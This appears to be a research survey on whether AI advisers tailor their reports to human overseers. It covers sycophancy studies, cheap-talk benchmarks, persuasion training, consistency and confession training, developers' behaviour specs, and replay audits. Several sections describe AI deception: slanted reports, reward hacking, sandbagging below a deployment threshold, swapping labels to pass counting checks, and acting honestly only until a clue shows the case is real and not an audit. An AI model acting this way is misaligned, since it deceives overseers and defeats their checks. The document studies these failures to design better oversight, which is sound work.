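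Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy arises when a model treats the user's opinion as stronger evidence than it is, so the models may not have been trying to please anyone. In another comparison, they told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a factual grader would. A wrong suggestion from the user had about the same effect in both cases. The models also switched answers more often when the same claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, the models that switched mostly chose the source's answer. The audience test can't rule out approval-seeking altogether, because the researchers told the models in both conditions that only correctness would affect their score.

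An overseer has a problem even if the model is only weighing evidence badly. If she says she thinks a plan is safe, and the model's report shifts towards "safe" as a result, she may mistake her own opinion for independent confirmation.

An overseer sometimes knows something the AI doesn't, such as that a test rig was broken last week. That is information about the state, so a fixed rule may use it. A good rule would use her evidence but ignore opinions she gives no evidence for. Opus 5 resists users' opinions better than Sonnet 5, but it also resists stronger evidence. It adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

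Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how models respond when a user objects to their answer. They replayed conversations with and without the objection, in about 760,000 runs with eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. On 240 moral judgements, the models that moved most when the user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that moved most when the user merely questioned the answer. A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini reverse its verdict 38 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge added 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Opus 5 didn't move under either kind of pressure.

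Pushback had far more effect when the model was already unsure. After the opposing opinion, Sonnet 5 reversed its verdict about 26 percentage points more often on average, but 92 points more often on the ten cases where its own answers were close to evenly split. An overseer most needs an independent report on borderline plans, and a model that behaves like this would mostly repeat her own view.

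Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have right answers. One model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected its mistakes, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Both kinds of change count as "flips" in an ordinary sycophancy score.

### A sender with a known bias

Sycophancy tests vary what the user believes, while Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, varied the model's own stakes. Their benchmark uses the theory of "cheap talk" that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, in which the receiver can't check the sender's messages and sending them doesn't directly affect payoffs. The sender also can't commit to a rule, unlike the sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

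The state ω is a random number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to ω, while the sender wants the action to be ω + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it wants.

If the receiver took every message at face value, the sender would exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the sender can reveal only which of several intervals contains the state. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so a larger bias b leaves room for fewer intervals. When b is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver responds with the midpoint, which is 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose state is exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 from both midpoints. The sender prefers the lower midpoint when the state is below 0.26 and the higher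 one when it is above, so it never gains by naming the wrong interval.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked each for a short message to the receiver. They logged 39,569 calls. The table compares how much the models revealed with how much they would have revealed in the most informative equilibrium, where 100% means the messages reveal the state completely and 0% means they reveal nothing. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required message format too often.

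| Bias b | Intervals in equilibrium | Information revealed in equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models mostly reported the state plus their bias (ω + b) instead of using intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

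These models revealed a great deal, but they didn't follow a fixed rule, because they reported a different number for the same state when the stakes changed. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. The benchmark's simulated receiver could do this because the researchers fitted it to the models' messages and the states behind them. A receiver who doesn't know the bias can't tell whether a report of 0.62 means a state of 0.50 with a bias of 0.12 or a state of 0.61 with a bias of 0.01. A receiver who takes the report at face value will choose the action the sender wants.

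The researchers then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20% to 64%. The other four models, which were not reasoning models, almost never did.

It isn't clear whether the successful models worked out the intervals or recalled a textbook formula. As a check, the researchers also gave the models an interval count too large for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false count and stated the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%.

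Using the intervals didn't help the models. The hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of eight models and four positive biases. Half of the 32 involve models that couldn't state the intervals, so this count partly measures the effect of a confusing hint.

For the stronger models, the reason is that once the receiver has learned what the messages mean, the sender loses less by revealing the state than by reporting only which of two intervals it lies in. A sender that reveals the state loses b², or 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12. With two intervals, the receiver also has to guess where in the interval the state lies, which adds (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035, and brings the sender's loss to about 0.050. For the same reason, the AI in the computing-time example did best by disclosing everything.

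A model that reveals the state in this game is therefore also acting in its own interest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues warn that their results don't show what the models would do where being vague would benefit them, and say they would test this next. The approval example is such a case, because the AI wins more approvals by mixing unsafe plans with safe ones than by disclosing everything.

### Training against a receiver

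Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their persuasion games on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. One language model, the sender, tries to persuade another, the receiver, of a claim from an existing debate dataset. The receiver rates the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The most persuasive sender, DeepSeek-R1, raised the receiver's score by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62 points.

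Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a small sender, Llama 3.2 3B, rewarding it for moving the receiver towards the claim. The receiver's weights didn't change, so the training was a search for whatever worked on that receiver. The sender's average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With one of the two training algorithms, the gain also rose against two receivers that weren't used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral 7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5 7B.

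Retraining a deployed model on users' reactions could work in the same way, since the new weights would reflect what had influenced people before. In Cheng and You's training set-up, the sender's prompt also includes the receiver's prior and both sides' payoffs. Freezing the trained sender would therefore produce an adaptive rule that takes the receiver's beliefs and the sender's stakes as inputs.

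The games provide less evidence about what the senders disclosed. Cheng and You report that stronger senders adapted their disclosure over the three rounds, but they measured only how much the messages differed from one another. A sender could score well on this measure by making a new argument each time, whether or not it withheld anything. The receivers were also language models, and they didn't know the sender's rule, whereas an overseer in the theory does.

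### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training is the most direct attempt to make a model's rule fixed. The developer adds an irrelevant cue to a question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trains the model to respond as it would without the cue. The model would do this perfectly if π(m | x, c) didn't depend on the cue, which is what a fixed rule requires.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the method. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the question without the cue, and the developer fine-tunes it to give the same answer when the cue is present. In activation consistency training (ACT), the developer trains the model so that its internal activity matches on the two prompts. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided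 sycophancy when a user suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 percentage points, and their accuracy on ordinary questions changed little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had less room to improve. It gained about 3 points from BCT, and its gain from ACT was within the margin of error.

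Consistency training can only copy the behaviour the model already shows without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first fine-tuned models to be sycophantic and then applied the method. Sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT, though BCT's effect varied a lot between runs. They explain that Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered plain questions soundly, whereas their own models were often sycophantic even on those questions.

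A consistent rule can therefore be a bad one. If a model reports three in seven unsafe plans as "safe" when it knows nothing about the overseer, perfect consistency training would teach it to do the same with every overseer.

The training may also teach the model to ignore too much. Gupta and colleagues applied four forms of consistency training to two small models and tested them with hints that were sometimes right. Before training, correct and wrong hints each swayed the models more than half the time on questions they would otherwise get wrong. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount, so the models had learned to discount hints without learning to tell which ones to believe.

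Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off with other remedies. When they told models not to defer to the user, or adjusted the internal activity of open-weight models to discourage deference, the models also became less willing to accept claims from credible sources. The drop in deference was closely correlated with the drop in willingness to accept credible claims.

The model may also learn to ignore a cue only where it appeared in training. Gupta and colleagues always placed the training hint before the question. When the hint was also there in testing, every method removed at least 80% of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. When the hint came after the answer options, ACT and a related method removed only 14% to 28%. The mechanism also stayed in place after training, since the researchers could still correct between 60% and 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors by resetting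 the attention heads that carry the hint.

An overseer can reveal her beliefs in far more ways than a developer can write into training pairs. She might ask three questions about security and none about cost, or sound impatient. A model that has learned to ignore "I think this plan is safe" might still respond to these cues.

Developers could apply the same method to the model's stakes. Every model in the cheap-talk benchmark reported the state exactly when it had no bias. A developer could train a model to give the same answers when the prompt gives it a bias, then test whether the training carries over to other kinds of stakes. But this would work only for stakes that the developer can add to or remove from a prompt. A goal that the model has in every conversation would affect its answers to both versions of the prompt equally, so the training would not change it.

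### Keeping the overseer's view from the reporter

A developer could also keep the overseer's view out of the model's input. One component would talk to her and turn her request into a neutral question, and a second would write the report from the plan and the test results. If her opinion never reached the second component, the report couldn't depend on it.

An experiment by Irpan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this might help. While Gemma 2 2B processed a question that included the user's suggestion, they overwrote its internal activity with a recording from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally and 64% after the better of the two training methods. The overwriting stopped when the model began its answer, so the suggestion could still influence what it wrote. Some of the remaining failures may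 also have been ordinary factual errors.

This experiment used multiple-choice questions, where the user's view is a separate phrase that is easy to cut out. In a real review, the overseer's view may be mixed with facts that the reporter needs. If she says she doubts a plan because the test rig was broken, the first component has to tell the reporter that the rig was broken without mentioning her doubt. It might still reveal the doubt through the questions it asks.

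Removing only part of the information helps less. *SWAY* describes a 2026 experiment in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when users spoke in the first person. Rewording "I think the plan is safe" as "Is the plan safe?" should therefore help. But hiding who holds an opinion would solve only part of the problem if the model still sees the opinion. Shapira and colleagues found that models also follow unsupported claims from neutral third parties, though less often than they follow the user's.

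This arrangement moves some of the power to steer the overseer to the first component. If it sees both the full report and her doubts, and decides which parts of the report to show her, it can tailor the selection to those doubts. To prevent this, the developer would have to pass the report on unedited. The second component may also have stakes of its own. Even if it knows nothing about the overseer, it could give everyone the same selection of true facts that favour approval.

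### Rewarding a separate honest report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to produce a second output, called a confession, in addition to its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task can keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

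Confession training aims to remove the model's stakes from its second output, the confession, so that a small reward for accuracy is enough. The model still knows exactly what it stood to gain from its first output.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly will usually be easier for a model than cheating on the confession, even though the reward model can make mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. It gets more reward on average by trying to fool them. Suppose also that if it denies cheating, it has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. An honest confession then earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half of the time, which is likely because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

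OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to label them with false word counts that the judge accepted. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and ran it through tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaves. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion.

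Barak and colleagues report an exception in a follow-up with an improved version of the training. One test told the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Training appeared to make confessions worse on this test. In most of the failures they examined, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold, so an overseer would not learn that the model's stakes were the reason.

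The method separates the two rewards only during training. If an overseer starts rejecting plans because of what the confessions reveal, a model whose goal is to get its plans approved has an incentive to confess less. Tests where the confession has no consequences wouldn't detect this.

A confession also covers only the instructions it assesses. If nobody has told the model to include evidence against its plan, it can leave that evidence out and honestly report no violations. A developer could add such an instruction, but Barak and colleagues point out that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and still not mention problems they didn't think to ask about.

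Confessions may also be a poor way to detect tailoring. Barak and colleagues tested whether monitors could tell that a hint or bias had influenced a model's answer. In many cases, a monitor that read the model's confession did worse than one that read its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. An overseer faces much the same problem when she wants to know whether her own opinion affected the AI's report.

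## Who could set the rule, and how would the overseer know it is kept?

An overseer can correct for a slanted report only if she knows the rule behind it and how reliably the AI follows that rule. How much she can know depends partly on who writes the rule.

### The AI, its developer or an outside body

| Who writes the rule | What the writer knows at the time | What the writer wants | What the overseer can read |
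|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | How reviewers usually think, and its own lasting goals | Perhaps approval for its plans | Only the AI's description of its rule |
| The developer | Its users in general, from past feedback | Sales and a good reputation | A published policy, but not the weights |
| An outside body, such as a regulator | The kind of decision, but less about the model | Usually nothing from any one approval | The whole rule, if the body publishes it |

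An AI that writes its own rule can steer an overseer without knowing anything about her in particular. It needs only a rough idea of how overseers differ to pick the single rule that works best for it. In the three-overseer example, that rule raised its approval rate from 30% to 43%. The overseer could ask the AI what rule it follows, but she would have only the AI's word for it.

A developer doesn't know the particular conversation either, but its commercial interest is the same in every conversation, so that interest doesn't average out. Suppose the developer gains 0.1 whenever a customer approves one of the AI's plans, because satisfied customers renew their subscriptions, and loses 5 in reputation whenever someone traces an unsafe plan's failure to the AI's report. If people trace one failure in ten, the expected loss from passing an unsafe plan is 0.5, and the developer does best with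 full disclosure. If they trace one in a hundred, the expected loss is 0.05, and the developer gains by letting the AI call some unsafe plans "safe".

An outside body has less reason to slant the rule but may write a bad one by mistake. It might require a standard safety test without knowing that three in seven unsafe plans pass it. The overseer with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 1/2 would then make 70 correct decisions in 100, the same as if the AI had chosen the test to steer her. If she took every pass as proof of safety and more than three in seven unsafe plans passed, she would do worse than with no test.

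A clear outside rule also needs enforcement. Drug companies in the United States must report the results of their clinical trials. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, of which only 41% met the one-year deadline.

### Behaviour documents as disclosure rules

Some AI developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic has a "constitution" for its Claude models. These are probably the closest thing to published disclosure rules for widely used AI systems.

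CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's revised Model Spec calls for models to be transparent about what they know and don't know, and to help users make their own decisions. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), promised people "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", but only in OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, so an overseer who reviewed plans through another company's software could not have relied on it.

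In the same version, OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 revision left these "red-line principles" unchanged. The principles mainly concern what people do with the models. On the model's own conduct, OpenAI wrote in February 2025 of "avoiding steering users with an agenda".

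The Spec is an adaptive rule because it requires the model to take account of who is asking. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a new section on using context, memory and personalisation. For example, when the model helps a user compare job offers, it may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets her correct them. It may also argue from a particular viewpoint if she explicitly asks, but it should not infer that viewpoint from what she seems to want to hear.

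This is a partial ban on tailoring. The model may let a person's stated priorities affect what it emphasises, but it must not let her apparent hopes affect its objectivity. When reviewing a plan, an AI could put costs first because the overseer had said they mattered most to her, and tell her it was doing so. The same permission would let it put a security problem on the last page. Whether that is helpful or manipulative depends on how serious the problem is, which the model has to judge for itself.

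OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar division, in which a model may adjust its tone and style to unstated preferences but should depart from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. For difficult cases, OpenAI gives the model lists of considerations to balance instead of a mechanical rule. Anthropic's constitution may leave even more to judgement, since thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. An overseer working from a description of good character would find it hard to predict which facts an AI will leave out of a report.

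The Spec also lets companies that build products on the model, and their users, shape the rule by giving the model instructions within limits that OpenAI sets. If a contractor configured the AI that reviews its plan, the contractor's stakes can affect the report. OpenAI promises never to use system messages (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) to compromise objectivity in its own products. That promise doesn't cover other companies' instructions, so an overseer would need to see those too.

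OpenAI addresses its own commercial interest by committing to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment concerns how OpenAI trains its models, so reading the document isn't enough to check whether OpenAI keeps it.

OpenAI also already knows something about overseers when it writes the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* record another revision on 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the October one, and OpenAI draws on public feedback and problems in deployment when it revises the text. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people and adopted some changes where they disagreed with the Spec, but it still chose the rule itself. Publishing the text at least lets an overseer see when the stated rule changes.

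OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and no training process covers every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models comply. The tests are designed to cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples, so they are better suited to finding broad failures than small differences in what a model tells different overseers.

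### When the AI keeps the rule only some of the time

The standard theory of persuasion assumes that the sender always follows the announced rule. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) relaxed this assumption. In their model, as Arieli and Stewart explain in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2026), there is some probability that the sender can freely change the message.

In the approval example, 30 of every 100 plans are safe. Suppose a developer announces a rule of full disclosure, but the AI sometimes departs from the rule and calls every plan "safe". The overseer can't tell which reports followed the rule.

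| How often the AI keeps the rule | Plans labelled "safe" | Share of these that are safe | Correct decisions if she knows how often it keeps the rule | Correct decisions if she thinks it always does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 44 | 68% | 86 | 86 |
| 50% | 65 | 46% | 70 | 65 |

If the AI keeps the rule 80% of the time, its reports are still useful. If it keeps the rule half the time, fewer than half of the plans it labels "safe" are safe, so an overseer who knows this rejects every plan. The reports become useless to her once the AI keeps the rule less than 4/7 (about 57%) of the time, even though every report that follows the rule is accurate. An overseer who wrongly believes the AI always keeps the rule does worse than she would with no reports.

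The result is different if the AI chose the announced rule for its own benefit. An AI that will keep its rule 80% of the time can announce that it calls only two in seven unsafe plans "safe", instead of three in seven. When it breaks the rule, it calls every unsafe plan "safe", so the overall share is still 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7. It still wins approval for 60% of plans, and the overseer still makes only 70 correct decisions. A rule that sounds stricter may therefore be no more informative, because the AI may have allowed for its own lapses.

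### When the labels add up

An overseer could count how often the AI uses each label. If she knows that 30% of plans are safe and the AI labels 65% of all plans "safe", it is not following a rule of full disclosure. But counting would miss an AI that swaps labels between plans, because the totals would stay the same. Lin and Liu (2024) study this problem. Their sender, as Dai and colleagues describe it, may switch to any strategy that produces the same distribution of messages.

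In the approval example, the AI gains nothing by swapping labels if it values all approvals equally, because under full disclosure it gets 30 approvals in 100 whichever plans it labels "safe". But suppose it scores 2 for an approved unsafe plan and 1 for an approved safe one, perhaps because the unsafe plans give it more access to the company's systems. It can then label 30 of the unsafe plans "safe" and the other 70 plans "unsafe". The counts still match the rule, and its score doubles from 30 to 60. An overseer who trusts the labels approves 30 unsafe plans and rejects all the safe ones, so only 40 of her 100 decisions are correct.

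The AI's gain from each swap is the value it places on approval of an unsafe plan minus the value it places on approval of a safe one. Counting alone therefore removes the incentive to swap only if the AI values approval of safe plans at least as much as approval of unsafe ones. Otherwise, someone has to check individual labels against what the plans turn out to do.

### Tests the overseer never sees

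An AI could also follow its announced rule and still undermine it with information from other sources. In the model by Dai and colleagues, a sender's private tests undermine its commitment to a public test only if both the receiver is unsure how many private tests the sender can run and the sender could still gain from selective disclosure after its best public test.

The original approval example doesn't meet the condition about selective disclosure. The overseer already approves every plan that the AI labels "safe", so the AI would gain nothing from further good news. The 3/7 rule can therefore hold no matter how many tests the AI might run in secret.

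This changes if the overseer has a third option. Suppose she can reject a plan, allow a limited trial or approve it outright, and these decisions are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the AI. As in Dai and colleagues' example, she allows a trial if she thinks the plan is at least 1/3 likely to be safe, and approves it outright if she thinks it is at least 2/3 likely to be safe. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans are safe.

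With full commitment, the AI's best test passes the 20 safe plans and 40 unsafe ones. All 60 get a trial, which earns the AI 120 points, compared with 60 under full disclosure. But an AI with a second, private test can examine each plan that passes and reveal the result only if it shows the plan is definitely safe. Plans shown to be safe then get outright approval, while the others still get a trial.

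If the overseer expects this, her belief that a plan without the extra proof is safe falls below 1/3, so she refuses the trial and the arrangement fails. Dai and colleagues call a belief "credible" if the sender couldn't gain by revealing any of the states that the receiver still considers possible. A belief of 1/3 isn't credible here, because proving a plan safe would raise the AI's score from 2 to 3.

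If the AI is equally likely to have one private test or none, its best equilibrium score under Dai and colleagues' formula is 105 points instead of 120. It can reach 105 with a stricter public test that only 25 of the unsafe plans pass. When it also has a private test, it uses one that the 20 safe plans and 10 of those 25 unsafe plans pass, and shows the overseer the passing results. She approves these 30 plans outright because exactly two-thirds of them are safe.

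The AI's inability to bind itself helps the overseer in this case. Under the 120-point rule, she never believes a plan is more than 1/3 likely to be safe. At 1/3 she is indifferent between a trial and rejection, so the reports have no value to her. With private tests, she sometimes learns enough to be clearly better off approving a plan.

The AI could restore its commitment if the overseer knew exactly how many private tests it could run. If she knew the number was five, it could run five meaningless tests and show her all the results, which would prove that it had hidden nothing. A complete log of the AI's tests could serve the same purpose. Such a log protects a rule that someone wrote for the overseer's benefit, but it also lets a self-interested AI return to the 120-point rule, so whether it helps her depends on who wrote the rule.

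Dai and colleagues prove that if the overseer is nearly certain of the exact number, some equilibrium gives the AI nearly its full-commitment payoff. However, if she also gives a tiny probability to infinitely many other numbers, there is another equilibrium in which the AI reveals everything. The theory doesn't determine which would occur. A public test that fully reveals the state avoids this problem, because private tests then add nothing.

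Arieli and Stewart remove the public experiment as well, so the sender commits to nothing. It runs all its experiments in private and chooses which results to show, but it can't falsify them. They prove that some equilibrium still gives the sender its full-commitment payoff if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver can punish unexpected disclosures severely enough. The punishment must be at least as bad for the sender, in every state, as anything the receiver would do under the full-commitment rule.

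In the paper's example, a company wants a customer to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. She adopts it if she is at least 3/4 sure that it is good. If the company could commit fully, it would choose a test that every good product and a third of bad ones pass. Suppose instead that it commits to nothing and can run one test half the time, two tests a quarter of the time, and so on. It picks a stricter test that only a fifth of bad products pass, repeats it as often as it can, and shows the customer one pass if it gets any. With repeated tries, a bad product still passes at least once a third of the time. The customer takes this into account, so a pass leaves her exactly 3/4 sure.

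The two papers seem to disagree about cases like the trial example. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the receiver may respond to an unexpected disclosure with any belief, and may even believe a plan is unsafe just after the AI has proved it safe. The threat of such a response can deter the AI from offering extra proof. Dai and colleagues require the receiver's beliefs to fit the evidence. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, and the sender cares only about the receiver's action, their condition is the same as Dai and colleagues' condition that beliefs be credible. A real overseer would presumably believe a proof, so the stricter version seems the better guide.

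### Replaying the same facts to different overseers

An auditor could check for tailoring by giving the AI the same plan and test results several times, each time with a different overseer. One overseer might write that she is inclined to approve, another that she doubts the plan, and a third that she needs to be three-quarters sure before approving. The auditor could also vary the AI's stakes, such as by telling it that approval would extend its permissions. The overseers must not give the AI different evidence about the plan, because even a fixed rule may respond to new facts.

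The auditor then compares what the AI reported, including which facts it left out and which it put first. Under a fixed rule, the reports may vary by chance, but they should vary in the same way for every overseer. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the plan is safe, because a consistent difference between overseers is evidence of tailoring either way. Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy tests are a simple version of this audit, with multiple-choice answers in place of reports.

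Large differences would be easy to detect. Suppose the AI calls an unsafe plan "safe" 3/7 of the time for a lenient overseer and 1/7 of the time for a strict one. By a standard sample-size calculation, about 35 replays for each overseer would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rates were 15% and 12%, the auditor would need about 2,000 replays for each overseer. That many replays would be impractical with human advisers but might be feasible with software.

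If the AI's choice depends on details of the plan rather than on chance, repeating one plan would give the same answer each time, so the auditor would need many different plans. The audit would also need scripted or simulated overseers who respond to the AI, since some tailoring might appear only after several exchanges. The audit would still miss an AI that gives every overseer the same one-sided selection of facts.

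### Why the AI must not recognise the audit

An AI that knows it is being audited can give every overseer the same report and go back to tailoring its reports afterwards. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse this problem with a model in which a principal tests an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. The AI may be aligned or misaligned, and it can take a good or a bad action in each test and in deployment. If it can tell tests from deployment, both types take the good action in every test, so the principal cannot use the results to tell which type the AI is.

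The proposed remedy is "imperfect recall", meaning that the AI does not remember earlier tests and cannot tell deployment from a test. It must therefore follow the same policy in both, though that policy may choose at random between a good action and a bad one. In a replay audit, the good action would be to give every overseer the same report, and the bad action would be to tailor the report to each overseer.

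A misaligned AI now faces a trade-off. Suppose it gets R if the principal deploys it and it takes the bad action, −1 if it takes the good action in deployment, and 0 if the principal never deploys it. If the principal deploys it only after N good actions in N tests, an AI that takes the good action with probability p expects to score

pᴺ[R(1 − p) − p].

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is its expected score if the principal deploys it. A higher p makes deployment more likely but less rewarding. The best choice is

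p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

If R is 9, a misaligned AI that faces one test takes the good action, and so passes, 45% of the time. With ten tests, it takes the good action 82% of the time but has only a 13% chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, that chance falls to 0.2%, while an aligned AI always passes. The misaligned AI never takes the good action more than 90% of the time, because deployment would then be worth less to it than not being deployed.

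These figures assume that the principal can recognise a bad action in a single test. An auditor can detect tailoring only by comparing reports, so one test in the model corresponds to a batch of replays, and a small amount of tailoring might still go unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, the principal can screen out misaligned AIs even if the AI sees clues about whether a case is real. The proof requires every clue the AI might see to have at least some minimum chance of appearing in a test. If real overseers make typing errors and attach old emails, some of the auditor's invented overseers should too. If a clue appeared only in real use, a misaligned AI could pass the audit by reporting honestly until it saw that clue.

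Chen and colleagues show that varying the number of tests at random can also work, but only if the principal can commit to the schedule. Even an AI that remembers every test wouldn't know which case was the first real one. However, the principal must sometimes deploy the AI at a point where a misaligned one would certainly take the bad action. A principal who can reconsider won't do this unless she already trusts the AI enough to deploy it without tests, so the tests give her no benefit. If the AI has imperfect recall, tests remain useful even if she can reconsider.

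Failing the tests must also have real consequences. If the principal would profit from deploying an AI she knew was misaligned, she would deploy it whatever the tests showed, and the AI would have no reason to take the good action. A developer is in this position if an AI that tailors its reports still sells well. Chen and colleagues show that a principal does better if she can commit to a pass mark. With many tests, she can set the mark just below R/(R + 1), and even a misaligned AI will then take the good action about that often. If R is 9, that is about 90% of the time. But the developer would have to withhold a profitable product that fell short of the mark.

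An outside auditor might find it easier to insist on the rule, but the developer is better placed to test whether the AI keeps it. The developer has the records of real conversations needed to build convincing replays, and it controls what the model remembers. Without access to both, an auditor would have to invent overseers from scratch, and the AI might learn to tell them from real ones.

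## How much usefulness is lost when disclosure cannot adapt?

A ban on tailoring stops a misaligned AI from fitting its report to the overseer's doubts, but it also stops an honest AI from adapting to her needs. How much usefulness is lost depends mostly on how much she can read and how well she reasons, and an ideal overseer would lose none.

### When full disclosure costs nothing

Full disclosure is a fixed rule, because it doesn't depend on who is reading. It is also, by Blackwell's comparison, at least as good as any other rule for a rational overseer with unlimited attention, whatever she believes or is deciding. An honest AI that tailored its report to her could only select from what full disclosure gives her, and she can make that selection herself.

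For example, the three overseers who approve plans at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 make no mistakes under full disclosure, so an honest AI could not improve their decisions by knowing which of them it faced.

The theory of persuasion takes the sender's preferences as given, but developers choose what they reward an AI for. If they penalised it heavily enough for withholding anything, full disclosure would be its best choice even if it also gained from approval. It might therefore seem that developers need not worry about when the AI chooses its rule.

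However, developers can only penalise what they can detect. The standard theory assumes that everyone knows the full list of possible states in advance and that the sender can't lie about which one is true. In practice, someone would have to list everything about a plan that might matter, which is rarely possible. An AI that has to fill in every entry could also fill some in falsely. The penalty applies to silence, so the developer still has to check whether the AI's report is true. Even a complete and honest report may be too long for anyone to read.

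### One forecast for many decisions

A probability is short and easy to read, and people can use the same one for different decisions. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) examines how well a single stream of forecasts can serve users whose goals the forecaster doesn't know. In the paper's example, a forecaster announces the chance of rain every morning. One user might use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella and another to decide whether to cancel a concert, and each acts as if the forecast were correct.

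They measure each user's regret against a simple benchmark, a forecaster who announces the same probability every day and happens to pick the true share of rainy days. Over T days, the regret is

Σ u(a(β), xₜ) − Σ u(a(pₜ), xₜ),

where pₜ is the forecast for day t, xₜ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, β is the share of days on which it rains, a(p) is the user's best action if the chance of rain is p, and u is her payoff, which lies between −1 and 1. The U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user with payoffs in this range could have.

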